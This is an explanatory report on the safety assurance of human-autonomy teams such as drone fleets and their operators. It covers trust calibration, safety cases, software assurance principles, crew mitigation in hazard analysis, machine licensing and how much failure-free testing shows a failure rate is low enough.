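# Assuring human-autonomy teams when data are insufficient, information is incomplete and outcomes are uncertain

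## Human-autonomy teams, assurance and three kinds of uncertainty

A human-autonomy team is one or more people and one or more machines with some independence of action, working interdependently towards a shared goal. Examples include a pilot flying alongside an uncrewed aircraft, a rescue crew with a search robot, and a remote operator looking after several delivery drones. If a mistake by such a team could kill someone, a regulator or commander has to decide whether to let it operate, often before anyone has much experience of it. That decision requires *assurance*, which is justified confidence, based on evidence and argument, that a system has a required property such as safety. Engineers have long experience of assuring machines, but much less of assuring a machine together with the person who depends on it, and less still when data are scarce, facts are missing and the same action can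 have different outcomes.

### Teammates and tools

People often rely on tools without forming a team with them. *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a chapter of a 2022 US National Academies report on military teams, gives the example of an infantry soldier who relies heavily on a gun, a helmet or a map. These are not team members, because they have neither capabilities interdependent with the soldier's nor a shared understanding of the task.

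*Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* (Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, 2025), a NASA paper, sets out three requirements for a team. People and machines must be interdependent, so that the work goes better with both present or cannot go ahead without both. They must pursue a collective goal, and the machine must perform its role with some operational independence. This independence has little to do with how clever the machine is. The National Academies committee treats autonomy as a question of "autonomy from whom" and "to do what". A spacecraft that shuts itself down on detecting a fault therefore has high autonomy for that one action, while a person who acts only on orders has low autonomy.

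The difference also shows in how people behave towards the machine. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) compares an autopilot with an autonomous drone that serves as a fighter pilot's wingman. The pilot's life may depend on either. The autopilot does a rigid, predictable job that the pilot can easily check, but the drone has to help the pilot in situations that nobody scripted, and the pilot must give up control and trust it to do so.

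A company might deliver parcels by drone, with one remote operator supervising several aircraft that are out of sight. The drones fly their own routes, steer around obstacles and work out whether they have enough charge to leave. The operator watches the fleet, deals with whatever the software cannot handle and can order any drone to land. This arrangement meets NASA's criteria, though only modestly, because one person could not fly all the aircraft by hand and the drones need somebody to handle cases their designers did not foresee. Neogi and colleagues describe a similar simulation by researchers at Pennsylvania State University, in which five electric vehicles made 60 flights in a simulated day. One vehicle had a degraded battery and, if nobody noticed, would eventually set out without enough energy to finish its trip. The researchers tried several forms of monitoring, and each missed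 some faults, raised some false alarms, or did both.

Researchers dispute whether today's machines deserve to be called teammates. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman prefers to call them "supertools". According to *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), he argues that calling machines teammates blurs who is responsible and encourages designers to imitate human company, while calling them tools keeps the person in control. The National Academies committee conceded in 2022 that the AI systems of the time fell well short of what a good teammate needs. It kept the metaphor, partly because the criteria for a good teammate give designers something to aim for, but denied that the word makes a machine a person's equal in authority or responsibility. It added that armies have long worked with animals. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, builds on the same comparison and proposes that people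 who use opaque autonomous systems should start out as "handlers", much like dog handlers, with clear responsibility for what the system does.

The label matters less to a safety engineer than how the work is divided. Neogi and colleagues observe that aviation rules assume the aircraft is the tool of a pilot who is responsible for flying it safely. A team can break that assumption by giving one member the authority to act and another the responsibility for the result. If a drone decides to take off but its operator is responsible for a crash, the operator has to monitor the drone's decision, and somebody has to show that the operator has enough time and information to do so.

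The dispute also affects how far anyone can use evidence from one team to judge another. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 54 experiments according to how the members depended on each other, who led and how they communicated. In the largest group, with 18 studies, one AI system assisted one person, who usually had the final say. They calculate that 25 of the studies (46%) would no longer count if a team had to include a machine that is uniquely capable and that people perceive as a teammate. One experiment put a single person in charge of five drones, but its arrangement matched none of the others. Many of the settings are also artificial. *Working with Agentic `Teammates'* (2026) lists chatbots with a single user, video-game bots and hidden humans playing the part of the AI. A finding from such a study may well hold for the drone operator, but somebody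 would have to argue for that on grounds other than that both are called teams.

### Trust, trustworthiness and assurance

*Trust* here means a person's attitude towards depending on a machine when the outcome is uncertain. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) takes a similar definition from a 2004 paper by John Lee and Katrina See, who treated trust as one of several influences on whether people rely on a machine, along with workload and confidence in their own ability. People can also trust a system in one respect but not another. Wood, following the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, separates trust in a system's performance from moral trust in it, and gives the example of a weapon that reliably finds and hits enemy vehicles but takes no account of civilians nearby.

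*Trustworthiness* is the degree to which a machine deserves trust in a given task and setting. Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses in the United States, breaks it into three requirements. The system must dependably do its job well when used correctly, it must dependably avoid doing undesirable things when used correctly, and the people meant to work with it must dependably use it correctly. Designers can easily overlook the third requirement. Tate's example is a self-driving car that needs its driver to take sudden, decisive action after hours of boredom. Such a car cannot be trustworthy, however well its software drives, because people are bad at that job.

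A person's trust is *calibrated* when it matches the machine's trustworthiness, though researchers still disagree about exactly how to define this match, according to *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024). Too much trust leads to misuse, which is relying on the machine when one should not. Early studies of computer decision aids found that people followed advice that was clearly wrong or irrelevant, which is called automation bias. Too little trust leads to disuse, which is neglecting a machine that could have helped. Mehrotra and colleagues cite a train accident in Baltimore, where one contributing factor was the operators' tendency to distrust information from their control systems. A drone operator could misuse a battery gauge by no longer checking it after months of correct readings, or disuse battery alarms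 by muting them after a week of false ones.

Calibrated trust is useful, but a team can have it and still be unsafe. The National Academies committee cites evidence that calibrated trust alone does not guarantee better performance, and that it makes no difference when the person and the machine tend to do well and badly on the same cases. For example, knowing that the drone's camera fails in fog is of little help to an operator who can see the drone's surroundings only through that camera.

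Raising trust alone does even less for safety. When American Airlines brought the Boeing 737 Max back into service after two fatal crashes and a long grounding, it publicised that the first flight carried the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. Tate argues that the passenger list may have reassured the public but was irrelevant to regulators, because it contained no information about the redesigned aircraft. For Tate, a system is *assured* when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to authorise its use in specified contexts. How much confidence they need depends on the system's risks and benefits.

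Engineers usually set out the grounds for that confidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument, with its evidence and assumptions, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Tate's broader term, "assurance case", also covers security and other properties. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles, which Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes as built around a safety case. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers have to demonstrate that the driving system "poses no unreasonable risk". The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft had no single pass mark for performance, so much depends on the quality of the argument. Assurance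 uncertainty is doubt about whether such an argument is complete and valid.

A safety case holds only for stated conditions. The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which a system's designers intend it to work. For the delivery drones, it might specify daylight, wind below a certain speed, a mapped district and a maximum number of aircraft per operator. Stating these limits does not show that the system works everywhere within them. Neogi and colleagues warn that developers may train machine-learning components on data that do not cover the whole domain.

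### Hou's three conditions

The three conditions come from the abstract of a conference talk, *Enabling Trust in Autonomous Human-Machine Teaming* (Hou, 2021). Ming Hou, a scientist at Defence Research and Development Canada, called trust a key challenge for safe teaming, one that grows with insufficient data, incomplete information and indeterministic conditions. Hou cited the 737 Max accidents and the COVID-19 pandemic as reminders of risk and of limited knowledge, and offered a trust model called IMPACTS as part of the answer. The abstract does not define any of the three conditions.

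The fourth item on Hou's list is "inexhaustive solutions for uncertain actions", an obscure phrase that probably means nobody can write down in advance every response an uncertain situation might call for. Evidence from aviation gives this reading some support. Neogi and colleagues cite a review of major incidents in which pilots prevented a potential catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions played a part in 55% of these incidents, and in over 45% of the malfunction cases the pilots had no checklist or set procedure to follow. If this reading is right, the fourth item is largely a matter of incomplete information, because the specification has a gap.

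In this report, *insufficient data* means too few or unrepresentative observations to estimate how often the system or team will fail. The drone company has recorded few flights, most of them in mild weather. *Incomplete information* means that the designer, the machine or the person lacks relevant facts, including facts that ought to be in the specification. For example, the operator's screen shows each battery's charge but only part of its internal wear. Conditions are *indeterministic* when the same known situation and action can lead to different outcomes. For example, two drones may leave with the same load on the same route and a gust may catch only one of them, or the operator may answer one alert in four seconds and an identical one in twenty.

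These conditions cut across the older distinction between *epistemic* and *aleatory* (or aleatoric) uncertainty. *Uncertainty in autonomous systems, part 1*, an overview from the German research institute Fraunhofer, gives the standard definitions. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more effort could in principle remove it, while aleatory uncertainty comes from inherently random processes.

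A small calculation shows why the difference matters. Suppose that long experience with one type of drone has put the chance of a failed delivery at 1 in 100. A second type is new, and the engineers think it equally likely that its chance of failure is zero or 2 in 100. For the very next flight the two types look the same, since either way the chance of failure comes to 1 in 100. Over 1,000 flights they look quite different. The old type should fail about ten times. The new one will fail either never or about twenty times, and ten failures would be a surprise. If *p* is the chance of failure on each flight, and flights are independent once *p* is fixed, then the variance of the number of failures *K* in *N* flights is

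Var(*K*) = *N* · E[*p*(1 − *p*)] + *N*² · Var(*p*)

The first term is the aleatory part and the second is the epistemic part. The total is 9.9 for the old type, all from chance, and 9.8 plus 100 for the new type. Not knowing *p* hardly matters on one flight but dominates over a thousand, because the same error in the estimate affects every flight. The company can reduce the epistemic part, since a few hundred flights would largely settle which value of *p* is right, but no amount of flying would make the old type's individual failures predictable.

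Insufficient data is epistemic uncertainty, but often about an aleatory quantity, the failure rate. Incomplete information is also epistemic. Fraunhofer's overview grades it from gaps that people know about, to gaps they are unaware of, to gaps they cannot become aware of. The company can plan a test for battery wear, which it knows it cannot fully observe, but not for a hazard that nobody has thought of. Indeterministic conditions are mostly aleatory.

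These kinds of uncertainty overlap, however. Suppose two drones show the same charge and one comes down short of its destination. This looks like chance to the operator, but a better sensor would have revealed the worn battery, and the operator would have known that the two situations differed. Insufficient data and incomplete information overlap in a similar way. Five hundred more flights in calm weather would give the company much more data but almost no information about winter storms.

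Human behaviour is even harder to classify. Fraunhofer's overview treats it as aleatory, and some of the variation in an operator's response times surely is. But Neogi and colleagues distinguish the limits of human cognition from poor performance caused by a badly designed task, and they note that an operator with too little to do may respond slowly. If the twenty-second response came after an hour with nothing to do, some of the apparent randomness was an effect of the job that the designers could have discovered and perhaps changed. Communication between people and machines adds another difficulty, for which Wenskovitch, Fallon and colleagues (2024) propose a separate category, "interaction uncertainty". An operator who reads "battery low" on the screen may not know whether the drone will land automatically or is waiting for an order, and the drone may be unable to detect whether the operator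 has seen the message.

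## Why uncertainty weakens the usual case for safety

Engineers were arguing that software was safe enough to fly airliners and shut down reactors long before drones chose their own routes, and each industry has its own standards, vocabulary and procedures for doing so. In *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, Hawkins, Habli and Kelly (2013) compared several of these standards and found four principles common to them, plus one that governs how much confidence the four require. They call the set "4+1". Applying these principles requires knowing a lot in advance about the software and its environment, and under each of Hou's three conditions some of that knowledge is missing.

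### The 4+1 principles

Engineers start with hazards, which are conditions of the whole system, such as a missing stall warning, that can lead to an accident. They must work out how software could contribute to each hazard and define safety requirements to address this. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of infusion pumps, which feed drugs into patients at a set rate. The software in some pumps registered one key press as several, so a nurse who entered 10 millilitres an hour might deliver 100. Once engineers know about this fault, they can easily write a requirement against it and test the pump.

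Incomplete information undermines this principle, because nobody can write a requirement against a hazard that nobody has thought of. All software has this problem, but autonomy makes it worse. In a paper on regulating autonomous systems, London and Danks point out that with ordinary cruise control, the driver judges whether the road and traffic suit a fixed speed. An autonomous car takes over that judgement, and people build such cars for situations they cannot specify beforehand. The delivery company has the same difficulty. It wants its drones to land only where it is safe, but nobody could test a drone against that requirement, and any list of unsafe places would leave some out. In *Assured Autonomy*, the report of a series of workshops, Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) call the lack of clear, usable requirements a significant bottleneck for verification.

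Engineers next break each requirement into more detailed ones that programmers can implement, and these must preserve the original intent. They failed to do so in the Airbus A320 that crashed at Warsaw in September 1993. Its designers had sensibly required that the spoilers and thrust reversers, which slow the aircraft after landing, never deploy in the air. In simplified form, the software released the spoilers only if each main landing gear carried more than 12 tons or the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. It released the thrust reversers only if the weight condition held. The Lufthansa crew banked for an expected crosswind but met a tailwind, so the aircraft touched down on one side, and the wheel on that side slid over the wet runway without spinning up. Neither condition held, and the pilots could not override the software. The aircraft left the runway and hit an embankment,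 killing two of the 70 people on board.

The software did exactly what its specification required. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2026) call this kind of weakness a *specification insufficiency*, meaning that the specified behaviour is unsafe in some circumstances. A *performance insufficiency* occurs when the specification is right but the machine cannot always meet it. For example, a drone's camera may be required to detect power lines but miss thin ones against a grey sky. Either weakness can stay hidden until a *triggering condition* exposes it, as the tailwind and standing water did at Warsaw. The two need different remedies. Engineers could have tested the A320's software against its specification for years without preventing the accident, and rewriting the drone's specification would not improve its camera's ability to detect thin lines.

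Warsaw was mainly a case of incomplete information, but in machine learning, insufficient data can do similar damage. Developers who train software often convey part of their intent through examples instead of written rules. If all their pictures of safe landing sites come from summer, nothing in those pictures teaches the drone to treat a snow-covered pond differently from a lawn. The person is another source of uncertainty. Hawkins and colleagues note that a pilot on a busy flight deck can miss a warning even when it appears exactly as required. CRUSER's *Beyond Human Error*, a project outline from the US Naval Postgraduate School, says that no current method links the desired properties of a whole system to software requirements that can be formally verified, particularly for human-machine teams.

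The third principle is that the finished software must satisfy its requirements. Engineers usually show this through tests and expert review, and sometimes through mathematical proof. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999, probably because its software shut down the descent engines too early. Inadequate testing, especially of how the software handled brief false signals from the touchdown sensors, contributed to the loss.

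Insufficient data is the main obstacle here. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) argue in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, that an autonomous system can meet too many combinations of inputs, memory contents, missions and possible actions for anyone to test even a representative sample. Drawing such a sample would require knowing how often each combination occurs, which usually nobody knows. The number of combinations grows even faster when the system shares the work with a person. Long test distances without a failure therefore support only modest claims about rare accidents.

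Physical tests are also limited in what Burton and colleagues call controllability, observability and repeatability. Testers have limited control over the conditions. The drone company, for example, cannot make a gust arrive two seconds before touchdown. Testers also cannot observe everything that matters. Sparrow and colleagues explain that when a machine responds wrongly, an outsider cannot tell whether it misperceived the scene, reasoned badly about it or chose a poor action, and each fault needs a different repair.

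Repeatability suffers most from indeterministic conditions. Suppose a drone drifts off its landing pad in one in five attempts under the same known conditions. The engineers change the software, repeat the test three times and see no drift. Even if the change had done nothing, the probability of three clean landings would be 0.8³, or 51%. They would need 14 clean landings in a row to bring that probability below 5%. Tests that include an operator are harder to repeat, because an operator who has seen the drone drift once will be watching for it next time.

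Engineers must also find and mitigate hazardous behaviour that the requirements don't cover. In August 2005, a Boeing 777 flying from Perth to Kuala Lumpur displayed false indications, and its autopilot behaved dangerously. One of its accelerometers had failed about four years earlier, and the software had correctly switched to a backup. When the backup also failed, the software returned to the first accelerometer, because restarting the unit had erased the record of the first failure. The pilots got back to Perth by disconnecting the autopilot, overriding the automatic commands and relying on information from air traffic control.

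Hawkins and colleagues find that the standards give this kind of software analysis less attention than anything else on their list. It depends on analysts imagining how a harmless-looking design decision might combine with later events, so incomplete information weakens it directly. With autonomous systems, analysts have more possibilities to consider. A system that keeps learning in service may reach states its designers cannot predict, and Topcu and colleagues warn that coordination between a machine and its operator can itself introduce dangerous failures. Even if the drone's software is free of errors and its operator is competent, a handover between them may leave each waiting for the other to act.

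The "+1" principle is that confidence should match the software's contribution to risk. On the Boeing 777, a failure of the primary flight computers could cause the loss of the aircraft, so the designers used triple redundancy and gathered extensive evidence, including mathematical proofs. The Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain has two protection systems for its reactor, one computerised and one hard-wired. Engineers judged the two systems sufficiently independent to divide the risk between them, so they could accept less evidence for the computerised one.

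Both decisions required an estimate of how much harm the software could do. Hawkins and colleagues mention that people have long debated that estimate for uncrewed aircraft. With data from only a few flights, the drone company may not know how much confidence it needs, let alone whether it has reached it. Accepting weaker evidence for the software because a person is watching, as Sizewell did because of its hard-wired system, is safe only if the person is independent of the software in the same way.

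### Doubt about the argument itself

A safety case can appear to satisfy all of these principles and still contain a mistake. Burton and colleagues call doubt about whether the argument is correct *assurance uncertainty*. It can be large even when the drone's estimated chance of failure is very small.

Suppose a safety case concludes that a drone will injure someone on one flight in a million. The regulator finds it convincing but thinks there is a 1% chance that it contains a serious flaw, such as a missed hazard, in which case the true figure would be one in a thousand. The regulator should then put the chance of injury on the next flight at

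0.99 × (1 / 1,000,000) + 0.01 × (1 / 1,000) ≈ 11 / 1,000,000

The total risk, about 11 in a million, is eleven times the figure in the safety case, and nearly all of it comes from doubt about the argument. If the company made the drone ten times safer under the argument's assumptions, the total would fall only to about 10 in a million. The company would gain much more by finding out whether the assumptions are true.

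These assumptions can also become false over time because, as Topcu and colleagues stress, an autonomous system's surroundings may change gradually or abruptly. For example, a safety case that assumes a district has only low houses does not cover that district after a builder puts up a crane.

Researchers disagree about how much of the traditional approach engineers can keep. Topcu and colleagues want a "major re-think" instead of repurposed existing practices. *The Safety of Autonomy*, a more conservative article from the University of York, argues that autonomous systems do not overturn established principles, such as the search for single points of failure, but that engineers must supplement or revise their methods. The 4+1 principles support the York position, because each still describes something worth knowing about a delivery drone, even though it is hard to find out.

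### The pilot as a safeguard

The 4+1 principles concern software, but the usual case for an aircraft's safety also depends on a pilot. For example, section 25.1302 of the US aviation regulations, *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew* (eCFR, August 2026), covers the equipment that crews of large aeroplanes use from their seats. It requires the operationally relevant behaviour of this equipment to be "predictable and unambiguous". The equipment must also let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task and, as far as practicable, manage the errors that people can reasonably be expected to make with it.

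*Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, allows a manufacturer to assume that the crew is qualified, has trained on the equipment and has passed checks in its use. Training and licensing fall outside the guidance. The safety case for an airliner therefore relies on engineers to show that the aircraft suits a trained pilot, and on the licensing system to supply trained pilots. The guidance does call for closer scrutiny of novel equipment, including designs that change the crew's tasks or responsibilities.

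This division depends on the rules' assumption that the aircraft is a pilot's tool. The law makes a similar assumption. Law Gazette reports that the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, saw a fundamental problem in aviation law's reliance on a "pilot in command". The term is naturally taken to mean a human on board, who may break the rules in some circumstances, and a parcel drone has no such person.

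Section 25.1302 does not apply to small drones, but its predictability requirement is reasonable for any machine that a person has to supervise. A drone that changes course because of wind and battery wear may be doing its job well and still surprise its operator. Designers could reduce the part of this surprise that comes from incomplete information by showing why the drone changed course or by limiting the drone to a few familiar manoeuvres, but they can do less about the part that comes from the wind.

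Hazard analysis depends on the pilot too. Under ARP4761A, a safety assessment standard from SAE International, analysts consider how each function of an aircraft could fail. For each failure, they describe the expected crew response and the effects on the aircraft and the people in it. If they expect the crew to notice the failure and deal with it in time, they can count on *human mitigation*, a reduction in risk attributed to the crew. According to Neogi and colleagues, to do this the crew needs enough time, enough awareness of the situation and skills that have not faded through disuse. But if the computer that controls the rotors of an eight-rotor aircraft fails catastrophically, it is unclear whether any pilot could recover.

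For conventional aircraft, analysts can often base the expected response on decades of experience. New kinds of team have no such history, so data on the response are insufficient too. After the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, authorities asked SAE committees to improve how safety assessments treat human factors. In 2025 Neogi and colleagues still found no well-established industry guidance on validating assumptions about crews. Some guidance is on its way. The *WG-63 SG-2* page from EUROCAE, the European aviation standards body, lists a draft report on human considerations in hazard assessments with a target date of June 2026. ifairworthy's *Human Factors Consideration in Aircraft and System Functional Hazard Assessments* describes a certification memorandum with a structured method for checking expected crew behaviour on large aeroplanes.

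Autonomy also creates work that may not appear in any job description. The operator who is responsible for a drone's decision to take off faces what Neogi and colleagues call an *authority-responsibility mismatch*. Their example is an aircraft that cruises on wings and lands on rotors. Earlier studies had found such aircraft hard to control during the transition between the two, so designers proposed an automatic hover mode. If the mode engages by itself below a certain speed, the machine has authority over the transition while the pilot remains responsible for the landing. The pilot then has to monitor the speed, the mode and the aircraft's response, so the automation reduces the pilot's workload less than expected.

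Busy people tend to put off this kind of monitoring because delaying other tasks has immediate consequences, whereas nobody notices a missed check when all is going well. Airlines counter this tendency with crew resource management, a set of working practices that makes cross-checking an explicit duty, but a lone drone operator has no second pilot to enforce it. *Beyond Human Error* predicts that military commanders will respond by avoiding even advanced machines as long as they remain responsible for what the machines do.

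A careful operator may still lack the information to catch the machine's mistakes. In the simulated drone deliveries described earlier, how well the team detected a degraded battery depended heavily on who held which information and when they checked. An operator who sees only the message "battery sufficient" has nothing to check the drone's conclusion against. Giving the operator all of the drone's data helps when the drone has reasoned badly from good measurements, but not when the measurements are wrong, because the operator is relying on them too.

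The cost of this dependence is easy to calculate. The chance that both miss a weak battery is

P(both miss) = P(drone misses) × P(operator misses, given that the drone has missed)

Suppose the drone misses 1 weak battery in 100 and the operator, checking separately, would miss 1 in 10. If their misses are independent, both will miss 1 weak battery in 1,000. But suppose half of the drone's misses come from a faulty sensor that also feeds the operator's screen. The operator will miss all of those batteries and a tenth of the others the drone missed. Together they will miss 5.5 in 1,000, more than five times the rate an analyst would calculate by assuming independence. The hard-wired system at Sizewell justified accepting weaker evidence for the computer because the two had sufficiently independent ways of failing. The drone operator needs a similarly independent check, such as a separate voltage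 sensor or a record of how the battery performed on its last ten flights.

### Could regulators license machines like pilots?

Regulators license human crews even though they are unpredictable too. Mark Roboff, then chairman of SAE's committee on AI in aviation, made this argument in Aviation Week's *How To Demonstrate AI System’s Safety* (about 2020). Examiners rely on ground school, flight training and a check ride, a practical test in the air, rather than studying a pilot's neurons. Roboff suggested treating neural networks in a similar way, with representative training data in place of ground school and demanding simulator tests in place of the check ride.

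The idea has gained some support since. *Assurance of Safety-Critical AI-Enabled Capabilities* (2026) compares ways of assuring human organisations, software and AI, and finds that some precepts for assuring human organisations carry over to AI more directly than they do through software assurance. In *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems*, Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues (2026) argue that familiar routines such as driving exams may build trust better than technical checklists. They may be right, but building trust in a machine does not show that the machine deserves it.

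The main reply is that a licence depends on much more than the test. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, points out in *A driver test for self driving cars* (2016) that a 12-year-old who drives brilliantly and knows all the rules still cannot get a licence, or even permission to practise on public roads with an adult. Applicants must also be old enough, because society uses age as a rough sign of maturity. In *Using a Driving Test as a Safety Metric* (2020), Koopman calls maturity of judgement the problematic part of such a test for a machine. That maturity matters more when there is no human driver to handle unusual situations.

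The US Navy makes the same distinction. It clears aircraft through an engineering process but qualifies pilots largely through trust, according to *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, a University of Maryland thesis. A commanding officer who declares a pilot fully qualified is trusting that pilot's decisions in abnormal conditions, which a short test covers least.

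An examiner can infer a great deal about a human pilot from a small sample of flying, because the pilot also has training and common sense. Someone who lands a helicopter well in a crosswind will almost certainly know not to land it on a crowd, and no examiner needs to check. It is less certain that a machine's behaviour in a test predicts what it will do elsewhere. Sparrow and colleagues conclude that machines will need explicit assurance against failures that people traditionally avoided through "human training and common sense". They add that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, perhaps at the same time. A drone's misjudgement could therefore recur across the whole fleet, whereas a human pilot's usually affects one aircraft.

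This reply is only that regulators cannot assume common sense in a machine as they routinely do in a person. A developer who wants credit for a drone's common sense has to supply evidence of it, which brings back the problem of untested situations. The reply does not show that machines lack common sense. Koopman was writing in 2016 and 2020, and a current AI model may well recognise a children's party. Human common sense is not that dependable either. The FAA guidance notes that crews contribute positively to safety, but also that accident analyses have found their performance and errors to be significant factors in most airliner accidents.

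Licensing can still be useful if regulators restrict what each licence permits as well as requiring an exam. *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) proposes licensing systems for stated missions in stated environments, and these systems will often be teams of people and machines. An uncrewed aircraft might first get a licence for light winds over flat terrain, then for either stronger winds or terrain with obstacles, and only later for both together. The scheme still relies on engineering evidence, and calls for formal methods during development, monitoring in operation and periodic recertification of systems that learn.

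IDA, the institute behind the proposal, adds that a regulator might in some cases certify only particular combinations of people and machines that work together dependably. The delivery company would then apply for a licence for one kind of drone supervised by an operator trained on it, with a limit on how many aircraft could fly at once. The regulator would have to decide how many safe flights by that combination are enough.

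## Statistical evidence: how much failure-free operation is enough

A regulator deciding how many safe flights are enough can start with a short calculation. It treats failures as independent events that occur at a constant average rate *r* per kilometre. The chance of covering a distance *m* without a failure is then

P(no failure in *m*) = exp(−*rm*)

The test should be long enough that a system with an unacceptable failure rate would probably have failed along the way. If the regulator accepts a 5% risk of passing such a system, the distance has to satisfy exp(−*rm*) = 0.05, so

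*m* = −ln(0.05) / *r* ≈ 3 / *r*

Suppose the limit for a fleet of driverless cars is one collision per 3.85 million km. The fleet would have to drive about 11.5 million km without a collision to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below the limit. This means that a fleet exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of driving that far without a collision. It doesn't mean that this fleet has a 95% chance of being below the limit, because that probability also depends on what engineers knew about the fleet before the test.

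A collision during the test need not end it, but the fleet then has to drive further. The probability that a fleet at the limit has at most one collision is exp(−*rm*)(1 + *rm*), which falls to 5% when *rm* is about 4.74, corresponding to 18.3 million km. Allowing two collisions raises the distance to 24.2 million km. The regulator has to fix the permitted number in advance. If the company may stop at 11.5 million km without a collision, or continue to 18.3 million km after one, a fleet at the limit will pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

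### From aircraft to cars

Collisions are fairly common, so these distances are achievable. Aviation has much stricter limits. The best-known limit, for catastrophic failures in civil airliners, is fewer than one per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that in this way would take three billion hours.

In 1993 Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked through a similar case at NASA. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission fails on average once in ten billion hours. Observing one failure would take more than a million years with one copy running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

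Debugging does not solve this problem. Butler and Finelli took data from an experiment in which one program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six versions, as programmers removed its bugs. They assumed that the trend would continue and calculated that the program would meet the aviation target once 23 bugs had been removed. Finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that progress slows because faults that cause frequent failures show up first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

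Littlewood and Strigini also asked what an observer who starts out knowing nothing about a system should expect after watching it run for a time *t*₀ without failure. Under their model of ignorance, the chance that it runs for a further time *t* is

P(no failure for a further *t*) = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failure. An observer who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours, but can test for only 1,000, must already have roughly that much confidence in the system before testing starts.

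Almost two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that they thought their message still held. They said the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its developer can afford, and was not the fixed number some readers had supposed. Some requirements had meanwhile become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was allowed one failure in a billion demands, compared with one in ten million at Sizewell B.

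The best-known version of this calculation for road vehicles is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock. The US death rate from crashes was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (about 440 million km) without a death. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour. If one death occurred, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles. For injuries and ordinary crashes, a few million failure-free miles would be enough.

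Answering other questions takes far more driving. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles if the cars were as dangerous as human drivers. If the cars' true death rate were 20% lower than that of human drivers, showing that they are safer would take about 5 billion miles. Even then, the test would succeed only about half the time, because the number of deaths varies by chance.

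*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises this last calculation, and similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo, for using the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. In the extreme case of a test with no deaths, the Gaussian formula puts the upper limit on the death rate at zero, however short the test was. The exponential formula above does not have this defect.

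Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before release. A commercial fleet of 3,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in about five months, but it would be carrying passengers, and the regulator needs the evidence before allowing that. Most attempts to reduce the required mileage therefore add some other kind of knowledge to the test.

### Using what engineers already know

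*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, objects to Kalra and Paddock that every company takes precautions before testing a car or a drone on the public, so it rarely begins in complete ignorance. Bayesian inference can use what the company already knows by combining the test results with a *prior distribution*, which describes how plausible each possible failure rate was before the test.

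Engineers can seldom justify a complete prior distribution. They may have good grounds for 90% confidence that a drone meets its design target, but no idea how far it falls short if it doesn't. When a test produces few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on what they assume about the rest of the prior. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that these extra assumptions risk "dangerously unsound reasoning".

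*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains conservative Bayesian inference, in which engineers state only the partial knowledge they can defend. The method then considers every prior distribution consistent with that knowledge and reports the result from the most pessimistic one.

Suppose the engineers are 90% confident that the failure rate is no more than a tenth of the limit *r*, and claim to know nothing else. The worst case puts all of that 90% at exactly a tenth of the limit, the highest rate that still meets the target. It puts the remaining 10% just above the limit, because a system that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest to catch. If θ is the engineers' initial confidence and ε is the target rate, then after a distance *m* without failure the confidence that the system is below the limit is at least

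θ exp(−ε*m*) / [θ exp(−ε*m*) + (1 − θ) exp(−*rm*)]

With these numbers, the conservative method gives 95% confidence at *m* = 0.83/*r*. For the death rate Kalra and Paddock used, that is 76 million miles instead of 275 million. If the engineers had assumed that any system missing its target would be ten times worse than the limit, the same 76 million miles would have given them more than 99.99% confidence. Nothing they knew justified that assumption, so the conservative method does not make it.

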